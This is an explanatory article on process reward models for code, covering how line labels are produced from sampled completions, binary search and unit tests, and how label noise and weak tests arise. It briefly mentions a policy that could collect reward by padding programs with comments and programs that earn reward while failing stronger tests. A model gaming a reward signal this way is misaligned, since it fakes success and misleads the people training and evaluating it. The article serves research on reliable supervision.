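# Process reward models for code: how lines are labelled correct or incorrect, and what wrong labels do

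## What the model predicts, and three meanings of a correct line

A process reward model (PRM) for code is a machine-learning model that reads a programming task and an unfinished program, then scores the program. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate programs, to steer a language model while it writes, or to train it with feedback on single lines. A PRM learns from partial programs, each with a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". These labels are hard to get because an unfinished program can't be run against its tests. Researchers instead obtain them indirectly by letting a model finish the program many times, planting bugs in working programs, running compilers and code checkers, or asking a model or a person. All of these methods mislabel some lines, and researchers must define a "correct" line before they can count the mistakes.

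### One reward at the end

A language model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as `best`, `=` or a line break. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the task and the text so far, then draws one, appends it and repeats. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) describes this in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the new state is the old text plus that token. The code-writing model is called the *policy*. A *prefix* is the first few lines of a program, and a *completion* is any text that turns a prefix into a full program.

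Unit tests grade a program by its output, and each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must give. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes the usual reward as 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, because a policy may make several hundred choices in one program and receive a single bit for all of them, with no indication of which choice caused a failure. On hard tasks, every attempt often gets the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. If a policy solves a task once in a thousand attempts and training draws 16 attempts, all 16 fail with probability 0.999¹⁶, or about 98%.

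A reward model is a second model that learns to predict a grade. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores only the finished solution, and can stand in for tests where none exist. A PRM scores every prefix, so a drop in the score between two lines indicates where something went wrong. Scoring prefixes also allows a search procedure to abandon a bad one before the program is finished, and allows training to use a *dense reward*, meaning reward at many points in the program.

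### From word problems to programs

Step-by-step supervision developed in mathematics, where solutions are written in steps that a person can check one by one. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with supervision of final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Policies trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for policies that imitated full human solutions. But the answer-trained policies made more reasoning errors. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of theirs had at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the imitators.

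OpenAI then ran the comparison with far more data and harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They tested the resulting PRM with best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. The PRM reached 78.2% on 500 held-out competition problems, beating both an ORM and a majority vote. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to credit assignment. An ORM trained only on the label "wrong" for a whole solution must learn to locate the error, whereas step labels give its position directly.

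Human annotators are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an automatic method. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and measured that potential by having a model continue from the step eight times. A *hard label* is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. A *soft label* is the fraction of continuations that reach it. Human annotators and sampled continuations are still the main sources of step labels in mathematics, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), which instead uses a formal proof checker.

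The new definition is easy to apply to code, since tests can check a program as a known answer checks a word problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, applied it to MBPP, a set of entry-level Python tasks, with each line as a step. Accuracy was only 0.92% higher than with an ORM. Dai and colleagues at ByteDance used a line-level PRM in reinforcement learning, for a different reason. In mathematics, a PRM helps catch bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. They argue that a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests, so for code the PRM's purpose is to provide a denser signal while the policy explores. This argument holds only if the tests catch most wrong programs.

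Public PRMs for code are still scarce. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), a study of decoding methods, needed one and found two. Neither had all three of released weights, a declared licence and a demonstration on function completion, and the study tried a mathematics PRM on Python instead.

### A small faulty function

The following function should return the second-largest distinct value in a list that has at least two distinct values.

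```
1  def second_largest(nums):
2      best = second = 0
3      for x in nums:
4          if x > best:
5              second, best = best, x
6          elif x > second and x != best:
7              second = x
8      return second
```

Line 2 starts both running values at 0, as though the list already contained a 0. For `[1, 2, 3]` the function still returns the correct answer, 2, but for `[3, -1]` it returns 0 instead of −1. It fails exactly when the second-largest distinct value is negative. A programmer would fix this by starting both values at minus infinity, without changing the other seven lines. If the unit tests include `[3, -1]`, the function gets a reward of 0, the same as a program unrelated to the task.

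So which lines should carry the label "incorrect"? There are at least three defensible answers, because the label can stand for three different things.

A *faulty line* is one that a programmer would say must change for the program to be correct. Here, only line 2 is faulty. Identifying one requires the whole program and some judgement. Rewriting line 8 could also repair the function, but people choose line 2 because they can see which algorithm the programmer intended.

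A prefix is *recoverable* if at least one completion turns it into a correct program. Let R(s, c) = 1 if prefix s followed by completion c is a correct program, and 0 if not. Then s is recoverable when the maximum of R(s, c) over all completions is 1. Lines 1 to 7 are recoverable even though they contain the fault, because line 8 could be `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]`. That expression removes duplicates, sorts the remaining values and takes the second from the end. It doesn't use `best` or `second`, so their bad starting values don't affect the result.

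*Success probability* is the chance p that a given policy completes a given prefix correctly. In symbols, p(s) = Σ π(c | s) · R(s, c), where π(c | s) is the probability that the policy writes completion c after prefix s. The value of p depends on the policy. For example, a policy that tends to re-read its own code has a higher p after line 2 than one that doesn't.

The table sets the three side by side. The probabilities are invented, but their shape is what one would expect of a middling policy.

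| Prefix ends at line | Is this line faulty? | Is the prefix recoverable? | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | 0.90 |
| 2 | **yes** | yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.42 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.30 |
| 5 | no | yes | 0.20 |
| 6 | no | yes | 0.12 |
| 7 | no | yes | 0.05 |
| 8 | no | **no** | 0 |

The fault is on line 2, and the prefix stays recoverable until line 8. The success probability p falls throughout, even though lines 3 to 7 contain nothing wrong. The value p(s) is the average of p over all the next lines the policy might write, weighted by their probabilities. After line 2, some of those possible lines lead to a recovery, for instance by resetting both variables. Whenever the policy writes an ordinary line instead, it loses some of the chance of recovering, and p falls. A PRM that had learned p perfectly would therefore lower its score on all five sound lines.

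### One name for several targets

In school mathematics the three meanings mostly coincide, and the early definitions did not separate them, which caused few problems. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning either a step with incorrect information or a step after which "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing it. The first condition describes a fault, and the second an unrecoverable prefix. Line 2 of `second_largest` meets only one of these conditions.

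A later paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), reserves the name PRM for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and calls a model that predicts future success a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and notes that others use "PRM" for models closer to value models. Work on code tends to use "PRM" in this value-like sense. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the likelihood that the partial solution leads to a correct final one. Dai and colleagues use all three meanings in one paper. They introduce the PRM as judging whether each line is correct, label a prefix by whether it can be extended "by any means" into a passing program, and describe the trained score as the likelihood of successful completion.

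An ORM can also belong on this list. The one that Uesato and colleagues trained gave a score after every step, and its label at each step was whether that sample went on to reach the right answer. Averaged over many samples, this label equals p. The kinds of reward model therefore differ much more in the label they learn from than in when they give a score.

For code, recoverability is the weakest of the three targets, because later lines can overwrite or ignore earlier ones. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case, in which a model submits a whole program, sees which tests failed, and submits another. Whether the new program is right depends only on the task and the new program, so the best achievable reward is the same from every state, however bad the previous attempts were. The paper calls this property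 one-step recoverability. *COBALT* (2026) builds on it, explaining that a poor action does limited damage to later steps. Recoverability is therefore uninformative as a label in this setting. If a task has any solution, every state is recoverable, and a PRM that had learned recoverability perfectly would give every state the same score.

Mistakes are harder to recover from when code is written line by line, because the earlier lines stay in the file. A prefix can no longer be completed into a correct program once it returns a wrong value, crashes, loops forever or destroys its input on some case that matters. Most bugs do none of these things before the last line or two. In Python, even the complete faulty function is recoverable if the policy may keep writing below line 8, because a second definition of `second_largest` replaces the first. Labelling schemes have to rule that out by fixing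 where the program ends.

Lines that come after a fault need a convention of their own, and the conventions differ:

- Uesato and colleagues label everything from the first major mistake onward "incorrect". In the example that is seven lines.
- *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, counts a step as incorrect if it contains an error or builds on one. Lines 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 qualify, because the later four read values that line 2 set. Line 7 is arguable: it reads only `x`, but it runs only when the comparison on line 6 comes out true.
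- *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) gives each step its own yes-or-no variable for whether that step contains an error. One line.
- Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first incorrect step, and Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team delete the steps after it. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise predict only the position of the first error, on the ground that correctness becomes ambiguous afterwards.

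One bug can thus yield anywhere from one to seven "incorrect" labels before anybody has made a labelling error.

### How long a step is

The discussion so far has treated a line as the unit. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) observes that code generation has no agreed definition of a step, and lists the candidates in use: a token, a line, or a natural-language "thought" that comes before the code.

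Labelling each token locates a fault most precisely. Line 2 of `second_largest`, for example, is fine up to the final `0`. But the function has about sixty tokens, so labelling each token's prefix with eight sampled completions would take about 480 completions, compared with 64 for its eight lines. Many of those prefixes also end in the middle of an expression, which makes them hard for a person to judge.

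Lines are the common compromise, and newlines are easy to find, but the unit is arbitrary. A programmer can fit `second_largest` into six lines by moving lines 5 and 7 up beside their conditions, or spread it over ten by giving every assignment its own line. Either change alters the number of labels but not the program's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, the *FunPRM* group, point out that some programs have hundreds of line-steps, which increases the computation needed. Dai and colleagues had to give comments a neutral label of 0, because a policy could otherwise collect reward by writing more of them. A line such as `if x > best:` means little until its body exists. Lines also don't simply run in the order they appear on the page. Line 4 runs once for every element of the list, and its first run already depends on a value from line 2.

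Whole functions make more meaningful steps, and *FunPRM* uses them, but a PRM can then only identify which function contains a fault. `second_largest` would be a single step, so a PRM would add nothing to an ORM.

Steps of a natural-language plan are even further from the bug. A plan for the example might be "scan the list once, keeping the two largest distinct values". That plan is sound, and the error appears only when the code sets the starting values, so no label on the plan can point to it. Li and colleagues labelled each plan step with the average pass rate of the programs that followed from it. A PRM trained on plan steps the way PRMs are trained in mathematics chose among candidates no better than random scores did. They also gave the PRM the finished code and the results of running it. This helped, but as *FunPRM* points out, a model that needs execution results cannot score an unfinished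 program, even though PRMs are meant to do so.

### Noise relative to a target

Label noise is disagreement between a label and the target it is supposed to represent. Its two types can be defined only after stating what "correct" means. A *false positive label* marks a prefix or line as correct when it is not correct in that sense, and a *false negative label* marks one as incorrect when it is correct.

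If one of eight completions sampled after lines 1 to 7 of `second_largest` happens to write `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]` and passes, the hard label is "correct". That is true if "correct" means recoverable, but a false positive if it means "no faulty line so far". The soft label is 1/8, or 0.125, which is 0.075 higher than the success probability in the table, 0.05. After lines 1 to 6, where p is 0.12, all eight completions fail with probability 0.88⁸, about 36%. If all eight fail, the hard label is "incorrect", which is a false negative for recoverability but happens to agree with the presence of a fault on line 2.

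More completions bring a soft label closer to p, but they don't reduce the gap between p and the presence of a fault, because the label doesn't measure faults. *SCAN* (2025), a study of noisy labels in mathematics, makes the same distinction. It argues that a PRM trained on sampled completions estimates the potential of the "completer", the model that finishes the solutions, rather than the correctness of the step, and it attributes the difference to imperfect completers. For code, this explains only part of the problem. A weak completer produces false negatives by failing on prefixes that a better one would finish. But a perfect completer could still turn `second_largest` into a working function after any line from 1 to 7. All seven prefixes would then be labelled "correct", with hard or soft labels, and the first error would appear to be at line 8, `return second`, six lines below the bug.

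## Labels from completing the prefix and running the tests

This method is popular because it needs only a model and a set of tests, with no annotators. The policy itself usually completes the prefix, and since no completer is perfect, the labels reflect its failures to finish correct prefixes as well as its repairs of incorrect ones.

### The labelling algorithm

Dai and colleagues start from a complete program of T lines that the policy has written. For every prefix, they want to know whether some completion would pass the tests. They can't try all completions, so they sample up to K = 20 from the policy. They also avoid sampling after every line, and instead use binary search to find one switch point, with "correct" labels before it and "incorrect" labels from there on:

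1. Take the middle line m of the search interval, which at first covers all T lines. Round down if there are two middle lines.
2. Let the policy write a completion after line m, join the two parts and run the unit tests. Repeat until one program passes every test or 20 have failed.
3. If a program passed, accept the prefix and continue the search in the lines after m. If none passed, reject the prefix, record m as the earliest failure so far, and continue in the lines before m.
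4. When no lines remain, label every line before the earliest failure +1, and label that line and all later ones −1.

Their illustration has five lines. The search accepts the prefix ending at line 3, moves to lines 4 and 5, and rejects the prefix ending at line 4. Lines 1 to 3 therefore get the label +1, and lines 4 and 5 get −1.

Sampling after every line of a 50-line program would take up to 50 × 20 = 1,000 completions. Binary search needs at most six midpoints, or 120 completions. Both figures are maximums, because sampling stops at the first completion that passes the tests, and a prefix with success probability p = 0.5 needs only about two attempts on average. However, binary search tests at most six of the 50 prefixes and infers the labels for the rest.

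The binary search comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined it with a tree that stores completions for reuse. With the same amount of computing, this method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from sampling after every step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a study of long mathematical solutions, reports that labelling nearly a million steps by sampling eight completions after each one took about 23,040 processor-hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 83 processor-seconds per step.

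Dai and colleagues used about 30,000 coding problems. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, they took five programs per problem from each of four checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training), or about 600,000 programs in total. At 16 lines per program, a full search takes up to 100 completions for each one, so labelling them all would take at most about 60 million completions.

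The four checkpoints came from steps 50, 100, 150 and 200 of a reinforcement learning run without a PRM. The policy writes different programs as it learns, so a PRM trained only on the starting model's programs would later have to score code unlike anything in its training data. Sampling from several stages covers more of what the policy is likely to write. However, the completions then come from four different models, and p differs between them.

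### How often a hard label misses a recoverable prefix

If the tests are perfect, sampling can make only one kind of mistake about recoverability. A passing completion proves that the prefix is recoverable, but 20 failures don't prove the opposite. (With imperfect tests, one false pass is enough to turn a hard label positive.)

Each completion independently fails with probability 1 − p, so all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and a hard label is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table gives the chance that a recoverable prefix is labelled "incorrect".

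| Success probability p | K = 8 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 82% | 37% |

With 20 completions, the label is almost always right for a prefix from which the policy passes the tests 30% of the time, but wrong 82% of the time if the policy passes only 1% of the time. If p is the chance that a completion passes, cutting the error rate to 5% takes about 3/p completions, which is 59 at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01.

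A hard label is a noisy test of whether p, the probability that a completion passes, is above a threshold that depends on K, the number of completions sampled. The two labels are equally likely when p = 1 − 2^(−1/K), which is about 0.034 for 20 completions and 0.083 for eight. Two teams that both define a correct prefix as one with a passing completion are therefore using different thresholds if they sample different numbers of completions.

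### One bad midpoint mislabels everything after it

Binary search works only if the answers switch once, from yes to no, as lines are added. True recoverability, meaning that some completion makes the program correct, has this property because adding a line can't make an unrecoverable prefix recoverable. For example, if a completion c makes a program's first seven lines correct, then line 7 followed by c does the same for the first six.

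The policy's success probability, p, lacks this property. It is an average over all the next lines the policy might write, so it can rise when the policy writes one of the better ones. In `second_largest`, line 2 starts both variables at 0 and p drops to 0.50. If the policy then writes `best = second = float("-inf")`, that line removes the fault and p might return to 0.90. The search relies only on the policy's successes to determine whether a prefix is recoverable, so it can reject an early prefix even if the policy would easily finish later extensions of it.

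In this example, the policy rarely solves a hard problem from scratch, but one eight-line attempt gets the difficult part right on lines 5 and 6 and has its only fault on line 8. The chance p that a completion passes the tests is 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 and 0 after lines 1 to 8. The search first tests the midpoint, line 4, where all 20 completions fail 36% of the time. When they do, the search moves to earlier lines and never tests lines 5 to 7, so those lines get −1 even though the policy could finish the program from line 7 four times in five. Lines 1 to 3 can also be mislabelled, since p is low there too. In about 11% of searches, all eight lines are labelled incorrect.

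A labeller that sampled after every line could correct this mistake. If any completion sampled after line 7 passes the tests, lines 1 to 4 must have been recoverable too, even if every completion sampled after line 4 failed. Binary search never samples after line 7, because once the completions from line 4 fail, it checks only earlier lines.

Luo and colleagues describe their search "Assuming no false positives or negatives", but acknowledge in their limitations that the labels contain both and that the effect on the reward model is uncertain. *Two Error Bounds of Imperfect Binary Search* (2017) gives some idea of how far such errors could shift the search result. It shows that if each comparison goes the wrong way with a fixed probability ε, the expected error in position is at most ε times the length of the list, or 2.5 lines for 50 lines and ε = 0.05.

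Assuming a fixed error rate is too optimistic here, because hard labels are wrong mostly where p is small. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies the case where comparisons get harder near the switch point. It describes the simple remedy of repeating each query until the whole search is reliable. If six midpoints share a 5% allowance for error, each one with p = 0.05 needs 94 completions, nearly five times as many as Dai and colleagues used. The analysis also assumes that the probabilities never reverse direction along the list, but a policy's p can rise and fall from one prefix to the next.

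Dai and colleagues' appendix includes a real example of this kind of mistake. The task is to find the shortest password that doesn't appear inside any string on a forbidden list. The policy's program reads the list, defines a helper function, and then starts a second function with the line `def generate_strong_password():`. The search labelled everything up to the end of the helper +1, and everything from the second function's header onward −1.

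If a label is meant to show whether the code so far can still be completed into a correct program, the header's label is provably wrong, as long as the tests are sound. At least one completion passed when it started right after the helper. That completion would still pass if it came after the header with `pass` as its body, because this only adds a function that does nothing. The trained PRM gave the header +0.87 and the next line, `password = "a"`, +0.93. Its scores turned negative only in the lines after that.

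### The search on the faulty function

For `second_largest`, the success probabilities assumed earlier are 0.90, 0.50, 0.42, 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and 0 after lines 1 to 8. The fault is on line 2, but prefixes ending as late as line 7 can still be completed into a program that passes the tests.

The first midpoint is line 4, where p = 0.30. At least one of 20 completions passes in 99.9% of searches, so the search almost always moves right, away from the fault. At the next midpoint, line 6, p = 0.12 and the search accepts the prefix 92% of the time. It then tests line 7, where p = 0.05 and the chance of acceptance is 64%. If it accepts line 7 as well, it tests line 8, the finished program, which always fails.

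Multiplying the probabilities along each path shows that the search returns line 8 as the first error in 59% of searches, line 7 in 33% and line 6 in 8%. The average is 7.5, five and a half lines after the bug. The chance that the search returns line 2 is below one in a billion, because all 20 completions would have to fail at line 4 and again at line 2, where half of all completions succeed.

The number of wrong labels depends on what a label is meant to show. If it should show whether the code so far can still be completed into a program that passes the tests, the 59% of searches that return line 8 label every line correctly, and the rest label one or more recoverable prefixes "incorrect". If it should show whether the code so far is free of faults, a search that returns line 8 wrongly labels all six lines from 2 to 7 "correct".

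More sampling makes the second problem worse. Raising the number of completions per midpoint from eight to 20 moves the average returned line from 6.6 to 7.5. Eight completions give a line closer to the fault only because the policy has fewer chances to repair the program.

### Soft labels and the size of a drop

A soft label is the fraction of the K completions that passed. Its mean is p, the probability that a completion passes, and its variance is p(1 − p)/K. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.18 with eight completions, 0.11 with 20 and 0.09 with 32. At p = 0.05 with 20 completions, the standard deviation is 0.049, about as large as p itself.

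Soft labels show how much p falls at each line, which the search for a switch point discards. In `second_largest`, p falls by 0.40 at line 2 and by no more than 0.12 at any later line, so sampling after every line and looking for the largest drop would have a fair chance of finding the bug. The smaller drops are mostly lost in noise. Between lines 5 and 6, p falls from 0.20 to 0.12, but with eight completions per line the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.18, more than twice the drop. It would take about 166 completions per line for that drop to equal two standard deviations.

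Wang and colleagues, who tested line labels on MBPP, use soft labels of this kind and call the method Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). The policy, Google's PaLM 2-S, wrote 32 programs for each of 384 training problems. The same model then completed each program 32 times from each line, and the line's label was the share of those completions that passed the tests. The programs averaged seven lines, so labelling even this small dataset took between two and three million completions.

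Choosing among finished programs requires combining the PRM's line scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores or took the lowest, and found little difference. Both rules work well when a low score reliably means a mistake. With MiPS labels, a low score may only mean that the policy often fails from that point, so one low score can cause a correct program to be passed over. Wang and colleagues tried ten rules and got better results from those that give weight to high scores, such as taking the maximum or adding up log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)) for a score s.

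On code, the choice of which lines to count also mattered. The table gives the percentage of MBPP problems solved when a reward model trained on PaLM 2-S programs chose among candidates from three models. The two PRM columns use summed log-odds.

| Model writing the programs | No reward model | ORM | PRM, all lines | PRM, last three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 41.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
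| PaLM 2-L | 42.4 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

With all lines counted, the PRM did worse than the ORM on programs from both PaLM models. It did better only when the researchers counted just the last three lines. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisier labels on early lines, where it is hard to predict how a solution will turn out. The variance formula depends on p and K but not on a line's position, which suggests a further reason, that an early line may carry little information about the candidate. Every answer to the example task starts with `def second_largest(nums):`, so even a perfect label on line 1 measures how hard the task is for the policy and can't separate a good program from a bad one.

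In mathematics, the evidence on whether to train with hard or soft labels is mixed:

- Luo and colleagues measured how well PRMs classify single steps. Soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy and hard labels 63.3%.
- The MiPS study compared the two on GSM8K with three base models. Soft labels with the maximum rule beat hard labels with the minimum rule by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Hard labels worked better with the minimum than with the maximum, which fits their tendency to overrate a step.
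- Zhang and colleagues at Qwen found no significant difference on 3 million samples. After they kept only the samples where a judge model agreed about the position of the error, hard labels were clearly better.

The Qwen team's explanation is that a correct step should score 1, but a soft label gives it a lower score whenever the policy might fail later. They also tried stricter hard labels, which counted a step as correct only if more than one, two or up to seven of the eight completions succeeded. Results got worse as the threshold rose. Wang and colleagues chose hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* partly for convenience, because they could then train an ordinary language model to output one of two special tokens without changing its architecture.

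Soft labels don't combine easily with Dai and colleagues' algorithm. Its binary search can fill in labels for untested lines only because a hard label has two values and should switch once. It gives no basis for estimating p on an unsampled line.

### Plan steps labelled through their programs

Li and colleagues label plan steps for CodePRM with average pass rates, a variant of the soft label. A search procedure builds a tree of plan steps and at various points has a model write a program that follows the plan so far. Each program's pass rate is the fraction of hidden tests it passes. In the paper's illustration, six programs have pass rates of 0.96, 0.86, 1.00, 0.52, 0.00 and 0.10. A step that leads to all six gets their average, 0.57, and a step that leads only to the last three gets 0.21.

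This number does not estimate p, because a program that fails one test in ten still contributes 0.9. Suppose ten tests check `second_largest` and only one has a negative second-largest value. A plan whose programs all contain the line 2 bug then gets a label of 0.9, where a MiPS label would be 0. Li and colleagues argue that a plan that leads to several nearly correct programs is a good plan, and that a yes-or-no label would treat it as worthless. In their comparison, pass-rate labels raised the average share of tests passed, but the share of problems fully solved stayed about the same as with yes-or-no labels.

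CodePRM has a large advantage because it is given the finished program and its results on public tests. GPT-4o-mini solved 54% of the introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, when CodePRM chose among up to 16 of its candidates, compared with 38% when the best of three openly available PRMs chose. Those PRMs weren't given the test results, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the labels. General-purpose models also judged plans better when Li and colleagues gave them the same results.

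Zhang and colleagues object in *FunPRM* that CodePRM can't score an unfinished program. A developer can get around this by finishing the program first and then scoring the plan. This works when searching over plans, which is how Li and colleagues use CodePRM. But every score then requires a completion and a test run, which a trained PRM is supposed to save, and CodePRM still can't give feedback on a program as the policy writes it.

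### The label depends on who completes the program

A label made from completions depends on both the prefix and the policy that completes it. Running the same search on `second_largest` with two more sets of invented probabilities shows how much the policy matters. A weak policy has p = 0.30 after line 1, then 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.001 and 0. A strong policy, which usually works around the bad starting values, has 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.80 and 0. The table shows how often a search with K = 20 returns each line as the first error.

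| First error returned | Weak policy | Middling policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2 (the fault) | 29% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Line 3 or 4 | 37% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Line 5 or 6 | 30% | 8% | under 1% |
| Line 7 | 3% | 33% | under 1% |
| Line 8 | under 1% | 59% | over 99% |

The weak policy is the best at locating this bug because it can't repair the program once line 2 is wrong. But it labels sound code poorly. On a hard problem where it successfully completes a correct prefix only once in a hundred attempts, that prefix is labelled "incorrect" 82% of the time. A stronger policy produces fewer of these false negatives, but it also hides more faults by repairing them.

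*SCAN* found both effects in mathematics. It compared labels from four completing models with human markings of the first error in 3,400 solutions, using eight completions per step. Labels that put the error too early were concentrated on questions the completing model seldom solved. Labels that put it too late were concentrated on questions the model often solved in the case of the stronger Qwen model, but were spread more evenly for the weaker Llama model. *Beyond the First Error* adds that models trained to re-examine their own reasoning make the problem of late labels worse, since they are more likely to correct an earlier bad step. For code, the equivalent is a policy that resets `best` and `second` after line 2.

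Using a larger model to complete the prefix does not necessarily bring the labels closer to human judgement. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with human step labels and found agreement of 61.0% to 66.5%. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%. The human labels record whether a step is right, so disagreement can come from unlucky sampling or from a wrong step that the model recovered from. Neither Dai and colleagues nor the MiPS study reports a comparable measurement for lines of code.

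The MiPS results are partial evidence that labels from PaLM 2-S describe more than that model's habits. In the MBPP table, the PRM trained on those labels helped with programs from PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as PaLM 2-S. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the PRM isn't overly specific to the model that produced its labels. But PaLM 2-L was barely better than PaLM 2-S on these problems. On programs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only clearly stronger model, the gain was 2.0 points, compared with 16.1 on programs from PaLM 2-S.

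For code, the clearest sign of a weak labeller is in the label counts that Dai and colleagues publish for their other policy, ByteDance's Doubao-Lite. Their full dataset has 838,000 programs, and 44% of its line labels are −1. About 208,000 of the programs answer problems for which the search found no acceptable prefix in any response, not even a first line. Based on the program counts and average program lengths, these programs carry more than 60% of all the −1 labels. Many of these labels must be wrong about whether the prefix could lead to a correct program, because a first line such as `n = int(input())` rarely rules one out. They reflect the policy's failure to solve the problem, and Dai and colleagues got better results when they left such programs out of the PRM's training data.

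## Errors in the unit tests themselves

Labelling by completion always ends with a test run, so any mistake in the tests becomes a mistake in the labels. A *false pass* is a wrong program that passes every test. A *false failure* is a correct program that fails at least one.

Suppose the tests for `second_largest` are `[1, 2, 3]`, `[10, 7]` and `[5, 5, 4]`, with expected answers 2, 7 and 4. The faulty function passes all three because none has a negative second-largest value. Any prefix that the policy finishes in the ordinary way also passes, so binary search accepts every midpoint and labels all eight lines +1. The bug doesn't show up in soft labels either, because a starting value of 0 does no harm under these tests and the success probability no longer drops at line 2.

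More tests don't necessarily help. The bug appears only when the second-largest value is negative, which happens in just 1.1% of random lists of ten numbers if each number is equally likely to be positive or negative. A suite of 100 such tests still misses the bug 34% of the time, while a single random list of two numbers exposes it 75% of the time.

### How often wrong programs pass

Dai and colleagues consider it "improbable for incorrect code to pass all tests". In *FunPRM*, Zhang and colleagues call test results on finished programs "clean" and use them to correct the noisier labels on unfinished ones. Dai and colleagues' training problems are in-house, so the nearest evidence on errors in their tests comes from audits of public test sets.

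Some of those audits measure the share of wrong programs that pass, while others measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. Suppose the tests let through 2% of wrong programs. If a policy solves a problem half the time, about 2% of its passing programs are wrong. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, about 66% are. Passing the tests is therefore a less reliable sign of correctness on hard problems, where dense feedback would be most useful.

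EvalPlus, a 2023 project, was an early attempt to strengthen weak tests. MBPP averages 3.1 tests per task, and EvalPlus generated about 105 more for each task it covered. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small Qwen coding model and found that 15.3% of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Some of those failures were due to flaws in the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward during training but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests, inputs that broke the task's own rules, or time limits.

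Contest problems have many more tests, along with large archives of human submissions already marked right or wrong. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used such submissions to check four public test sets on 2,000 problems. One of the four, *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a rebuilt version of CodeContests. Half of the problems needed a special checking program, typically because they have several valid answers. The table gives percentages of submissions.

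| Test set | Wrong programs that pass: ordinary problems | Wrong programs that pass: special checker | Correct programs that fail: ordinary problems | Correct programs that fail: special checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| HardTests | 20.8 | 24.6 | 1.7 | 13.4 |
| TACO | 16.3 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 17.3 |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| CodeContests+ with targeted tests | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

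The four existing sets let through between 14% and 25% of wrong programs. The rate may be lower for a policy's completions, because people usually submit programs that already work on the examples in the problem statement, whereas a weak policy's failures may crash or print nonsense, which even poor tests catch. Still, only the rate in the last row is low enough to be called "improbable".

False passes also occur on live contest sites. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an earlier study of 939 problems from the contest site AtCoder, in which extra random tests exposed wrong programs among the accepted submissions for 43.1% of the problems.

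### Tests for whole repositories

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. A model writes a *patch* (a set of edits to the project's files), and the project's own tests grade it. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can miss mistakes in a different patch. For example, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting feature whose test covered missing data only when both the x and y values had gaps, so an incorrect patch passed.

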